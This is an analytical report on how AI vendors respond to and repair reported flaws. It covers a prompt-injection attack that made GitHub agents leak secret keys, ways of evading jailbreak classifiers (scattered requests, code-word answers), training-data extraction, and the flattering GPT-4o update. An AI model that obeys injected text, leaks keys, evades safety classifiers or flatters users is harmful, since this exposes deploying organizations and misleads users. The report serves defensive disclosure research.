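GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code, and its GitHub Actions service runs tasks automatically, such as testing each proposed change. Several vendors offer AI agents that run on GitHub Actions and can review changes or answer bug reports. To do this work, an agent reads text written by strangers and may have access to secret keys that unlock other services.

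The security researcher Aonan Guan found that an attacker could use such text to make an agent reveal the keys. With Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, he confirmed the problem in agents from three vendors. The responses in the table below come from Guan's *Comment And Control* (2026), except for Google's repair, which comes from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

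| Agent (vendor) | Payment | Vendor's explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | $100 | "Not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and expanded the warnings in its documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | $1,337 | None quoted | Added protective wording to the agent's standing instructions |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub, which Microsoft owns) | $500 | "Previously identified architectural limitation" | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

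Guan reported the attack to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic asked him whether the attack could reach more sensitive data, raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 after he showed that it could, and paid him in November, according to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026). GitHub first closed his report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then examined the agent's code and showed that GitHub had built protections against this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the case and paid him in March 2026.

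Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's and Anthropic's repairs left the underlying problem in place. Google's agent still had the same tools. Anthropic had removed one command, but Guan would have allowed only the tools that a code review needs. He thought a modified version of the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work, though he hadn't tried to get fully around the repair.

Four parties could have reduced the risk.

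| Party | Who it is here | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The company that trained the agent's model | Train the model to resist hidden instructions |
| Tool maker | Anthropic, Google or GitHub | Limit the agent's tools and keep keys out of its reach |
| Deploying organization | The company or project that runs the agent on its code | Decide whose text the agent reads and which keys it holds |
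| User | Anyone who relies on the resulting software | Very little beyond installing updates |

Anthropic passed much of the work to the organization that deploys the agent. In its documentation, Anthropic advises using the agent only on trusted contributions and requiring a maintainer's approval before the agent runs on an outsider's change. Anthropic has good reason to do this, since only the organization knows which keys it has connected and how much damage a thief could do with them.

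On the other hand, one change by the tool maker protects every organization that installs the update, while organizations have to change settings one project at a time. The tool maker also knew about the attack, and many of the organizations probably did not. Lyons reports that none of the three vendors issued a CVE record or a public advisory. Guan said he knew that some users had set their systems to stay on a vulnerable version, so they would not get a repair automatically. The Next Web points out that the scanners companies use to find known flaws would not warn them either.

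Withholding an advisory can protect these users for a while, since an advisory also informs attackers. That argument weakened considerably after Guan published his own report in April 2026, because attackers could then read about the flaw while organizations that relied on official notices might still not have heard about it.

Staying silent about a flaw also lowers the vendor's share of the losses. A company that discovers that its key was stolen may not know which tool leaked it, so it has no specific vendor to blame or sue.

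### The case for calling it expected behavior

None of the vendors answered Lyons's questions, but their replies to Guan and the design of the service suggest a reasonable defense.

An agent that reviews outside contributions has to read them, so its maker cannot simply block the text that carries the attack. Guan agrees on this point, describing the injected text as context that the agent is meant to process, unlike the malformed input behind many ordinary software bugs. GitHub Actions also withholds secrets by default when a change comes from an outsider's copy of a project, so some of the exposed projects had chosen a less strict setting. For Copilot, a person had to assign the attacker's request to the agent.

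A vendor may also doubt that a CVE record would be useful. A record usually lets users see which version removes the flaw, but here no version removed it completely. If vendors created a record for every way of misleading an agent, the catalogue could fill with entries that nobody can close.

These are good reasons not to promise a root-cause fix, but weaker reasons not to tell users. Anthropic itself rated the flaw critical, and Guan got past three separate layers of protection that GitHub had built. An advisory could have stated that the repair was partial and listed the settings that reduce the risk. Anthropic put much of that advice in its documentation, but an organization that had installed the agent months earlier had little reason to reread it.

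Vendors also use "expected behavior" to mean two different things: that the agent works as intended, or that they know about a weakness and have not found a way to remove it. In the second case, the vulnerability remains open after the report is closed. GitHub's final reply to Guan was clearly of the second kind.

Anthropic handled another flaw much faster. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code GitHub Action, a more general agent than the one Guan first tested, could also expose keys. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic released a mitigation six days later. Anthropic had already isolated one of the agent's tools from the keys, so when Microsoft's researchers found that another tool lacked the same isolation, nobody had to argue about whether the agent was supposed to protect the keys in that situation.

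That agreement may explain the speed, but other explanations are possible. The report came from one of the world's largest software companies, two weeks after Guan's findings appeared in the press. The repair was also narrow, blocking access only to particular files.

Microsoft, too, asks deploying organizations to take many precautions. It advises them never to let one agent combine text from outsiders, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or send data out. It also recommends a separate key with minimal permissions for each automated task, and alerts for unusual use. Following this advice would prevent many thefts whether or not the model resists hidden instructions. But some organizations install an agent because it combines those abilities, and the advice would make it less useful to them.

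### One flaw reported to many vendors

Reporting the same flaw to many vendors at once is a better way to compare them than looking at how they handle different flaws, because some flaws are harder to fix than others.

*Trojan Source*, a paper by Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge, showed that invisible text-formatting characters can make a human reviewer see different source code from what the computer processes. The problem affected most compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, and most code editors and repositories.

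About half of the compiler maintainers Boucher and Anderson contacted about the Trojan Source attack were working on patches or had promised them during the disclosure period, according to iTnews' *Most programming languages vulnerable to Trojan Source attack*. Boucher and Anderson described the others as "dragging their feet". All the maintainers had heard about the same type of attack at about the same time, so the difficulty of discovering or understanding it can't explain much of the difference. Some compilers may have been harder to change than others.

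Uncertainty about who should act may have contributed. Boucher and Anderson recommended a lasting repair in compilers, but they also described defenses for editors, repositories and the systems that assemble finished programs. Compiler maintainers and editor developers could each reasonably expect the other to act, since compilers can reject the characters and editors can make them visible. The makers and users of GitHub agents are in much the same position.

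In *Talking Trojan*, Boucher and Anderson (2022) treat the disclosure as a natural experiment. They compare companies to nonprofit projects, and companies that handled their own reports to those that outsourced the work. They also document their own dealings with bug bounty programs and with government bodies that help people who find flaws.

*Talking Trojan* (2022), a post on the research group blog Light Blue Touchpaper, concludes that commercial bounty programs and disclosure to many vendors have conflicting incentives, and calls the mismatch "potentially dangerous". The conflict could arise because a company pays for a bounty program to learn about flaws in its own products, and gains little when the finder spends time warning its competitors. If the program also requires secrecy, the finder may have to choose between getting paid and warning other vendors. Participants in the private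 jailbreak bounties face a similar choice, and a flaw shared by several companies' models could let users get help with a biological weapon.

Boucher and Anderson also compare the response with what happened with an earlier flaw, Bad Characters, which, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, affected almost all large language-processing tools. That attack also manipulated text in ways people don't notice.

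The two cases are probably the closest we have to a direct comparison between AI and ordinary software, since the attacks were related and some of the same researchers handled both disclosures. But the potential harm also differed, so any difference in how the vendors responded would be hard to interpret. A compromised program can damage every computer that runs it, while an attack on a translation tool may only produce a bad translation. A vendor could therefore have rated Bad Characters as less serious for reasons unrelated to AI.

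The comparison is also old, since both disclosures took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few AI vendors had any process for such reports. The three responses to Guan are more recent. Every vendor eventually accepted the report and paid for it, but they still differed over what they owed their users afterwards.

### Who owns the flaw inside a company

Several teams usually have to cooperate on a repair, although the economic model treats a vendor as a single decision-maker. A security team may receive the report of a prompt injection, while a product team owns the affected feature and another team trains the model. Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams in fixing EchoLeak because the type of attack was new.

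The same incentive problem can occur inside the company. Suppose the vendor bears one-ninth of its users' losses, but the product team responsible for the repair bears only a quarter of the company's share, because the security and legal departments deal with the rest. The team then bears 1/36 of users' losses. If the team sets the schedule, the repair takes 180 days in this illustration, twice as long as would suit the company and six times as long as would be best for everyone.

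Developers often provide no clear way to get a jailbreak to the right team, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who write that they have had to contact people on those teams personally to draw attention to their findings. Gleave's organization has contacts that most researchers lack, but developers still decide by themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on its findings.

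A company can reduce this problem by making one person responsible for vulnerability reports. Lindsey Cerkovnik has joined Anthropic as Head of Vulnerability Disclosure and Security Community, according to SecurityWeek. Someone in that kind of role can find the right team and press it for an answer, but how quickly the flaw is fixed depends on whether they can also get engineers assigned to it.

Behavioral flaws are especially likely to lack an owner, because there is no attacker and often no breach. OpenAI had this problem in 2026 after AI agents filled a German wiki. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm. The incident fitted neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article also cites a Reuters report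 that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI acknowledged that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such information.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses unwanted model behavior. The framework is voluntary. OpenAI released it with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

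The process should help with ownership, since an employee who notices a model misbehaving now has somewhere to report it. The six reports are also evidence against a strong version of the argument about liability, because OpenAI documented and published evidence of problems in its own models, at least when it could choose which evidence to publish. It is too early to tell whether the framework shortens repairs, since investigating and announcing a behavior doesn't remove it.

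A company may also have several processes that each cover part of the problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* estimates the severity and probability of risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks and from loss of control. It draws on monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. A universal jailbreak that helps with weapons clearly falls under this framework. A coding agent that leaks a customer's key more obviously falls to product security, though the same model team might be responsible for both weaknesses.

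### Release schedules, staff and computing power

A finished repair may still have to wait, as Cursor's did for its next major release. Vendors group changes together because every release needs testing, and testing ten repairs together takes less work than testing each one separately. The resulting delay doesn't depend on how hard the flaw was to fix. If a vendor releases a new version every 30 days and repairs are ready at random times, each repair waits 15 days on average.

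A shortage of staff does more harm, because it can make the backlog grow without limit. If a team can handle 10 reports a week but receives 12, its backlog grows by 104 reports in a year. Better severity scores would change which reports wait, but only more staff, fewer reports or quicker repairs would reduce the number waiting.

Repairs to a model itself may have to wait for computing power as well as people. Retraining a model and testing the result use the same kinds of chips that the developer needs to serve customers and build its next model. A safeguard classifier that checks every request adds a running cost for as long as the developer uses it. In the illustration, retraining and running a classifier would both raise the cost of repair.

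These shortages probably delay some repairs, but there is very little public evidence. AI companies do not appear to publish how many people repair reported flaws, how much computing power they set aside for it, or how often they put a new feature ahead of a repair. Most first-hand accounts come from the people who reported the flaws, who see only the companies' replies. When Cognition stopped answering Rehberger about Devin, the cause could have been a lost report, a lack of engineers, or a decision that the repair wasn't worth making. It would be easier to tell these causes apart with internal records of when the report reached the team responsible, when someone began work, and when the repair was ready for release.

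## How a model is repaired, and why the repair often falls short

A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted together, so a programmer can't repair it by rewriting a faulty line of code. Nobody knows how to change a few weights to remove one weakness without affecting anything else. Developers therefore use less direct repairs, which the table lists roughly from fastest to slowest.

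| Repair | What changes | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The vendor puts an earlier version back into service | About 24 hours for GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation | Less than a day in the same case |
| Safeguard classifier | A separate model learns to block the attack | 16 to 24 hours per threat at one security company, including about two hours of staff work |
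| Product change | The software around the model limits what it can do | 6 to 29 days in the quicker coding-agent cases |
| Further training | The model's own weights | Often months |
| New model | The whole model | No public timing for a specific report |

### Rollbacks and system prompts

The best-documented fast repair dealt with a behavioral flaw. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

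- 24–25 April: OpenAI releases the update.
- 26–27 April: Staff watch early usage and feedback, and by Sunday the 27th they know something is wrong.
- Late on 27 April: OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- 28 April: OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.

The system prompt was the quicker repair here because OpenAI spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable.

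OpenAI had two advantages that vendors usually lack when fixing a vulnerability. It noticed the flaw through its own monitoring, so it didn't have to triage an outside report, and it could roll back to a recent version without the flaw. A rollback is much less useful against a jailbreak if the older model is just as easy to trick.

The rollback also removed the update's intended improvements, including better use of memory and fresher data, but OpenAI could do it without first finding the cause. Its early view was that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined to make the model flatter people. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

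OpenAI had to change its tests to stop the flaw from coming back. The update had done well in automated evaluations and a small user trial. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add such a test and treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a release.

A system prompt is easy to change, but the model may not follow it. Google's repair in the Guan case added protective wording of this kind but left the agent's tools unchanged.

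### Blocking an attack without removing its cause

In 2023, researchers found that a simple repetitive prompt could make ChatGPT print passages it had memorized from its training data, including personal contact details. They extracted several megabytes of this data for about $200. They told OpenAI in late August and published 90 days later.

By then the attack no longer worked, SecurityWeek reported, but the researchers believed OpenAI had blocked only their method. The model still contained the memorized text, and other prompts might still make the model depart from its trained behavior. A filter for repetitive prompts is only a mitigation, because a root-cause fix would have to deal with the memorization itself.

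Even the mitigation may not have covered every way of reaching the model. A reporter for The Decoder tried the attack through Microsoft's cloud service, and the model repeated the word for a while and then produced random text. The reporter couldn't confirm that this text came from training data. Through OpenAI's own service, a similar model repeated the word endlessly, and GPT-4 blocked the attack.

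Later work suggests the researchers were right about the cause. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table shows the best result for each model on the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Attempts needed to get past its safeguards | Share of the book extracted |
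|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Most of the experiments with other books recovered 10% or less of the text. GPT-4.1's safeguards meant the attack took much more work, and the model refused to continue after the first chapter. That is a useful mitigation, but the part of the chapter the model produced shows that it had memorized at least some of the book.

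Ahmed and colleagues reported their attack to the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days, after which it still worked on some of the systems. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by 29 November, which stopped the attack there, but nothing in the paper suggests that Anthropic removed it because of the report.

Further training can also make a model output memorized text again. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes an earlier experiment that recovered pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT after training it further through OpenAI's public service. How much text can be recovered this way is disputed. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another 2026 paper, reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books, but Cooper objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words,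 while the usual standard is about 37.

### Teaching a classifier to recognize new attacks

A safeguard classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects and performs only one task, so a developer can retrain it far more often.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing one example. They tried six types on three models, including encoded requests and conversations that gradually approach a forbidden topic. For each type, a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the example, aimed at different kinds of harmful help. The researchers then trained a classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests.

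The retrained classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6% on average, and of altered versions that were not in its training data by 93.6%. It blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. The imitations were essential, because the success rate across both sets of attacks was about 12% without them and 1.3% with all 1,000.

The experiment also tested repairs that needed fewer resources. Filters that matched particular text patterns worked well against attacks of the same type but noticeably worse against altered versions. Adding protective wording to each request helped at first, but extra imitations barely improved the results.

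These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument that a developer can do something useful with a jailbreak report even if it can't prevent jailbreaks in general. But the experiment began after someone had noticed the attack, and a classifier can't learn from a report that nobody has read. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single harmful answer can cause great damage, and that attackers who know the method may design attacks to evade it.

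Attackers also change their methods after a classifier is in place. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this makes a classifier outdated. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month's prompts missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Researchers retrained a jailbreak classifier every week, treating its own labels for the previous week's prompts as correct. With the false-alarm rate held at 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period fell from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with human labels for every prompt did no better.

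This worked because the attacks in the data changed slowly. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, so the classifier probably processed much of the same wording repeatedly. It caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attempts from two families of computer-generated attacks that were not in the data.

Piet and colleagues built a second system to detect unfamiliar attacks. When a prompt produced a harmful answer, the system replaced the harmful request inside it with ten others and checked how many kinds of harm the model would help with. It caught 51% and 79% of successful attempts from the same two families. Its false-alarm rate was about 1%, so they suggest using it to alert staff, who could add new attacks to the classifier's training data.

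By 2026 at least one company was doing this kind of retraining routinely. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April. Staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and preparing at least 30 examples. The system then writes about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, checks them, retrains the classifier and tests the result. This takes 16 to 24 hours in all, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand.

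In its first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on the other, an attack in a less widely used language, because the models that wrote the training examples were weak in that language.

Sangfor's figures leave out any wait before staff turned to the threat, so they are not times to fix as vulnerability reports use the term. Three of the six threats that Ming and colleagues examine closely were new topics to block, such as help with gambling, rather than jailbreaks. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it would miss a jailbreak spread over a long conversation.

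Other researchers are trying to remove people from the process. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a safeguard that searches for new public jailbreak datasets every week or month and adds them to its collection. This search could not find a jailbreak that was only reported privately. In *DARWIN* (2026), an attacking model continually generates new jailbreaks and a classifier trains on them. Across nine benchmarks, the classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content and missed about one harmful item in 20.

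Retraining a classifier on a new threat can also reduce its accuracy on existing ones, as *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) points out. The paper proposes training a separate specialist for each new threat instead. Sangfor retrains its classifier from the same starting point each time, using examples kept from every earlier threat. The classifier's scores on the earlier threats stayed high, but the training set grows with each repair.

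### When more examples are not enough

Some attacks succeed because a classifier checks only part of an exchange. Anthropic's earlier classifiers checked the user's request and the model's answer separately. Attackers got past the request check by scattering a harmful request through harmless-looking material, and past the answer check by having the model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the request.

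Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two checks with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts as before. This was closer to a root-cause fix for the classifier than training it on each new code. But the underlying model could still produce the dangerous answer if an attacker found another way past the classifier.

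The new classifier needed about 50% more computing power than the old pair. Anthropic reduced this by first running a check on the model's internal activity that takes very little computing power, then sending only about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier. The final version used 3.5% as much computing power as the old pair. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

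A classifier can reduce the harm from an attack even when the attack gets past it, because disguising a request often makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right, but only 32% and 49% under two of the disguises. Since some disguises lower accuracy less than others, attackers could look for those that preserve more of it.

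### The cost of false alarms

If a chatbot receives 100 million harmless requests a day, a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.1% of them will turn away 100,000 requests every day.

Suppose the chatbot also receives 10,000 jailbreak attempts a day and the classifier catches 99.7% of them, as the one retrained weekly did. It blocks 9,970 jailbreaks and 100,000 harmless requests, so about 91% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Harmless requests are so much more common than jailbreaks that even a tiny error rate on them accounts for most of the blocks.

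A stricter setting can block many more harmless requests while stopping few additional jailbreaks. When Piet and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%, their classifier caught 99.8% of jailbreaks instead of 99.7%. In this example, the change would stop ten more jailbreaks a day but also block 900,000 more harmless requests. That could be worth it if each jailbreak might help someone make a weapon, but it is hardly worth it if most of them produce insults.

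Anthropic's final classifier refused 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, compared with 0.38% reported for an earlier system. On 100 million requests, those rates would mean 50,000 and 380,000 refusals. Both rates include correct refusals, so the false-alarm rates must be lower. False alarms probably affect chemistry students more often than people asking for recipes, because the classifier screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

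Retraining can reduce false alarms as well as missed attacks. Sangfor's original classifier treated role-play itself as suspicious and wrongly blocked 67% of the harmless requests in a test of role-play jailbreaks. After it was retrained on both harmless role-play and attacks, it blocked 1.7%. A developer that trained only on the reported attack would risk making the classifier block more harmless requests, and needs to test a new classifier on ordinary requests before releasing it. Testing takes time, but without it, the repair for one jailbreak could cause a fault that many more people notice.

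### Limiting what a fooled model can do

A product's maker can also leave the model as it is and change how the product handles the model's output. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, studied such repairs in open-source software. They reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities and found 41 that an attacker could exploit only through a language model, for example by getting it to write a malicious command that the program then ran. They compared these with 75 vulnerabilities in the same kind of software that did not depend on the model's behavior.

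| | Through a model (41) | Not through a model (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines changed by the developers' patch | 43 | 14 |
| Median files changed | 1 | 1 |
| Average share repaired by automated methods | 25.8% | 36.6% |

The automated results come from 20 combinations of repair tools and AI models, the best of which repaired 54% of the 41 flaws. Stronger models have appeared since, so these rates are probably out of date. The gap between the two groups may also have other causes. Without adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 42% lower for flaws that pass through a model, but only 22% lower after Ma and colleagues adjusted for differences such as programming language, severity and year together.

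A larger patch doesn't necessarily take longer to write, but the failed repairs help explain why these flaws are hard to fix. In one application, a model wrote database queries, and an attacker could make it write one that created unwanted files. An AI repair tool blocked any query containing a suspicious word, including harmless ones. The application's developers instead set the database to refuse the dangerous action, however the query was worded.

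Another application displayed the model's answers on a web page without removing malicious code. The AI tool's patch cleaned the answers in one part of the program. It stopped three versions of the attack, but a message that took another path still reached the page uncleaned. The developers' patch cleaned every message just before displaying it.

In both cases the AI tool tried to recognize a bad output, while the developers controlled the point where a bad output could do harm. Of the failed automated repairs, 27% to 44%, depending on the tool, kept the software working but left some form of the attack possible. Another 11% to 25% stopped the attack but broke something that users needed. Human developers of agent frameworks also release incomplete fixes, closing one route to a flaw while leaving a similar one open.

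### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection differs fundamentally from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website becomes a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. The agency therefore thinks prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

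OpenAI takes a similar view. In the same month, it wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). But it expected a fast cycle of finding and blocking attacks to keep reducing the risk (ITPro).

Both organizations may well be right about the model, but a product can be safe against a particular attack even if its model is not. In the 2026 patch study, Ma and colleagues fed malicious model outputs directly into the software, as if an attacker had already fooled the model, and the developers' patches stopped them. This shows that a developer can block a specific attack route without making the model harder to fool. It doesn't show how complete the patches were, because the team kept only attack variants that the official patch blocked.

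A case from August 2026 shows the danger of relying on a classifier instead. According to Willison, a classifier supervising Claude's actions allowed a command that started malicious software, then blocked Claude when it noticed the problem and tried to stop the software. Willison concluded that the only safe way to run an agent that might attract attackers is in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the files and network connections the agent can reach. A reader objected that this was not a classic prompt injection, since Claude had not followed instructions from the website. The distinction matters little for the repair, because a sandbox limits the damage however the attacker misleads the agent.

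A sandbox does much less to stop misuse of an ability that the agent needs. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive. An agent that handles email has to be able to send it, so the obvious safeguard is for the agent to ask the user before sending. That would prevent the resignation if the user read the message, but an agent that asks about every email saves little time.

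The Record reports that an NCSC article mentioned one proposed solution whose own author admitted it would "massively limit" what agents can do. The NCSC recommends managing the remaining risk through how systems are designed and operated, which may include not using agents for some tasks.

It is reasonable to say that prompt injection can't be fixed in today's general-purpose agents, but that is a poor reason to close an individual report, as some vendors do when they exclude flaws that have no direct patch. A vendor can often remove the route by which stolen data leaves or keep secret keys out of the agent's reach, and these repairs still work when an attacker finds new wording. Whether a vendor will make them depends largely on how much less useful the agent becomes.

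### Further training and new models

Training the model itself to resist an attack can help every product that uses the model, including those whose makers never heard about the flaw. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an automated attacker to find weaknesses in the browser agent before criminals do. OpenAI then trained an update against attacks like the one that sent the resignation.

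This kind of repair is slow and expensive for a large model. Piet and colleagues note that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. The repair can also damage other behavior, because training for one purpose changes weights the model uses for many others. The flattering version of GPT-4o came from ordinary training changes that had each looked like an improvement. A developer that trains against a jailbreak therefore has to test whether the attack still works and recheck the model's general behavior.

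Training on known attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to new ones. OpenAI calls prompt injection a long-term problem and expects to keep strengthening its defenses.

A developer has the most freedom when it trains a new model. It can change the training data, which might reduce memorization, or build in protections that would be hard to add later. But a new model can also make an old flaw worse, as Google's did with invisible text. Someone therefore has to try the old attacks on the replacement to find out whether the reported flaws are fixed.

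### Why released weights cannot be recalled

A rollback works only if the developer controls the computers that run the model. As a commentator told Marketing AI Institute, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o if it had released the model for download. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a corrected version and remove the old one from its website, but it can't delete copies that other people have saved or shared.

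Ordinary software has a similar problem, since some people never install updates, though most of them would benefit from updating because the flaw puts them at risk. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and benefits from keeping the vulnerable copy. Someone who runs the model privately can also avoid the other repairs by writing a different system prompt, leaving out the classifier, or training the model further to undo its safeguards.

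Releasing a corrected version works better against prompt injection and bugs in the surrounding software than against jailbreaks. Whoever runs the model could be a victim of the first two, so they will usually want the corrected version, and a quick public notice can help a lot. For jailbreaks, the developer has to do most of the work before release, because a corrected version mainly reaches people who were not going to misuse the old one.

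## Publication deadlines

If only the finder and the vendor know about a flaw, the vendor can take as long as it likes to fix it. A disclosure deadline limits that freedom, because the finder says at the start that it will publish the flaw on a certain date whether or not a fix exists. Most of the evidence on whether deadlines work comes from ordinary software.

### How a deadline works

Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, popularized the 90-day deadline. Until November 2026, its *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor met the deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users had time to install the patch. A vendor that needed slightly longer could ask for a 14-day grace period. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had seven days to release a patch.

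Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report, whatever the vendor has done. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

| When the vendor releases a patch | Details appear under the old rule | Details appear under the new 90-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 |
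| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Day 120 | Day 90 |
| No patch in sight | Day 90 | Day 90 |

The new rule gives vendors more reason to release patches early. Under the old rule, users had 30 days to install a patch whether it came out on day 47 or day 83. Now they have 43 days in the first case and seven in the second.

Silvanovich dropped the 30-day wait because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so holding back the details protects few people. The old rule also took too much negotiation. Project Zero often had to write to a vendor several times to agree on whether one flaw was fixed, and it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Whether a flaw has been fixed no longer affects the publication date.

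Other organizations set different limits. The table draws on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, and the policy of Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

| Organization | Deadline | When it allows more time | Wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Changes to standards or to core parts of an operating system | None stated |
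| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Rarely, at its own discretion | None stated |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | Rare exceptions, such as some hardware flaws | None; details appear at the deadline |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 14 days if the vendor is making progress; longer for unusually complex repairs | About 30 days before full technical details |
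| Transluce | Generally 60 days at most for security vulnerabilities; case by case for behavioral flaws | By agreement, if the developer is making a good-faith effort | None stated |

Of these, only Transluce wrote its deadline specifically for AI systems. Anthropic's deadlines apply to flaws that its models find in other people's software. They don't cover flaws that outsiders report in Claude, and Anthropic's bounty policy sets no date for fixing those.

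Disclosure programs also differ in what they publish at the deadline. The Zero Day Initiative releases a limited advisory with mitigation advice, while Project Zero makes its full technical report public, so a vendor risks more by missing Project Zero's deadline.

A flaw's severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find it, so Project Zero ignores severity when it sets the publication date. But expected harm depends on both the chance of discovery and the damage that would follow, so there is also a case for Anthropic's shorter limit on serious flaws. However, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a flaw medium instead of high.

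### How much publication has to hurt

In the earlier illustration, a vendor that bore one-ninth of its users' losses took 90 days to fix a flaw, when 30 days would have been best for everyone. Suppose the finder now publishes on day 30, and more attackers learn of the flaw, so that users' losses rise from $10,000 a day to *b*. If the vendor fixes the flaw on some later day *t*, its cost is:

K/t + s × a × 30 + s × b × (t − 30)

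This is lowest at t = √(K/(s × b)), if that falls after day 30. If it falls earlier, every day past the deadline costs the vendor more than it saves, so the vendor fixes the flaw on day 30.

With b = $160,000, the formula gives 22.5 days, so the vendor meets the deadline. With b = $40,000, it gives 45 days, so the vendor misses the deadline by 15 days.

| Deadline | Losses per day after publication | Days to fix | Cost of repair | Total losses from the flaw | Cost to everyone |
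|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Day 30 | $160,000 | 30 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Day 30 | $40,000 | 45 | $200,000 | $900,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Day 45 | $40,000 | 45 | $200,000 | $450,000 | $650,000 |

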